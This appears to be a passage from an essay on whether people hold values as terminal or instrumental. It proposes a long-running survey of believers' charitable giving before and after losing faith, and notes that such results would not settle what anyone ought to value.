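None of these researchers directly measured whether a value was terminal. They recorded what people did or felt, usually after the belief had changed. By then, no one could have told Lien and Bao apart, even with the neighbour's medicine.

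A long-running survey could apply a similar test to people while they still believe. Researchers could ask believers who give to charity whether they would still give if God wanted them to plant trees instead, and whether they would stop if someone else fed the poor just as well. When some of them later lost their faith, the researchers could find out who still gave, who had found another cause, and who had stopped but wished that God existed. They would need to ask about belief in God separately from church membership, and to allow for friends and routines that stayed the same. People may predict their own reactions badly, but researchers could measure the errors by comparing the predictions with the later answers.

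Even the results of such a survey would not settle what anyone should value. Suppose every monk and nun who gave up the idea of a lasting self still feared losing it. A Buddhist teacher could accept this result and regard the fear as a mistake that takes years of meditation to correct. Johnston could accept it too, but regard the fear as a reasonable concern that never depended on a theory of the self, and so give a frightened monk the opposite advice.
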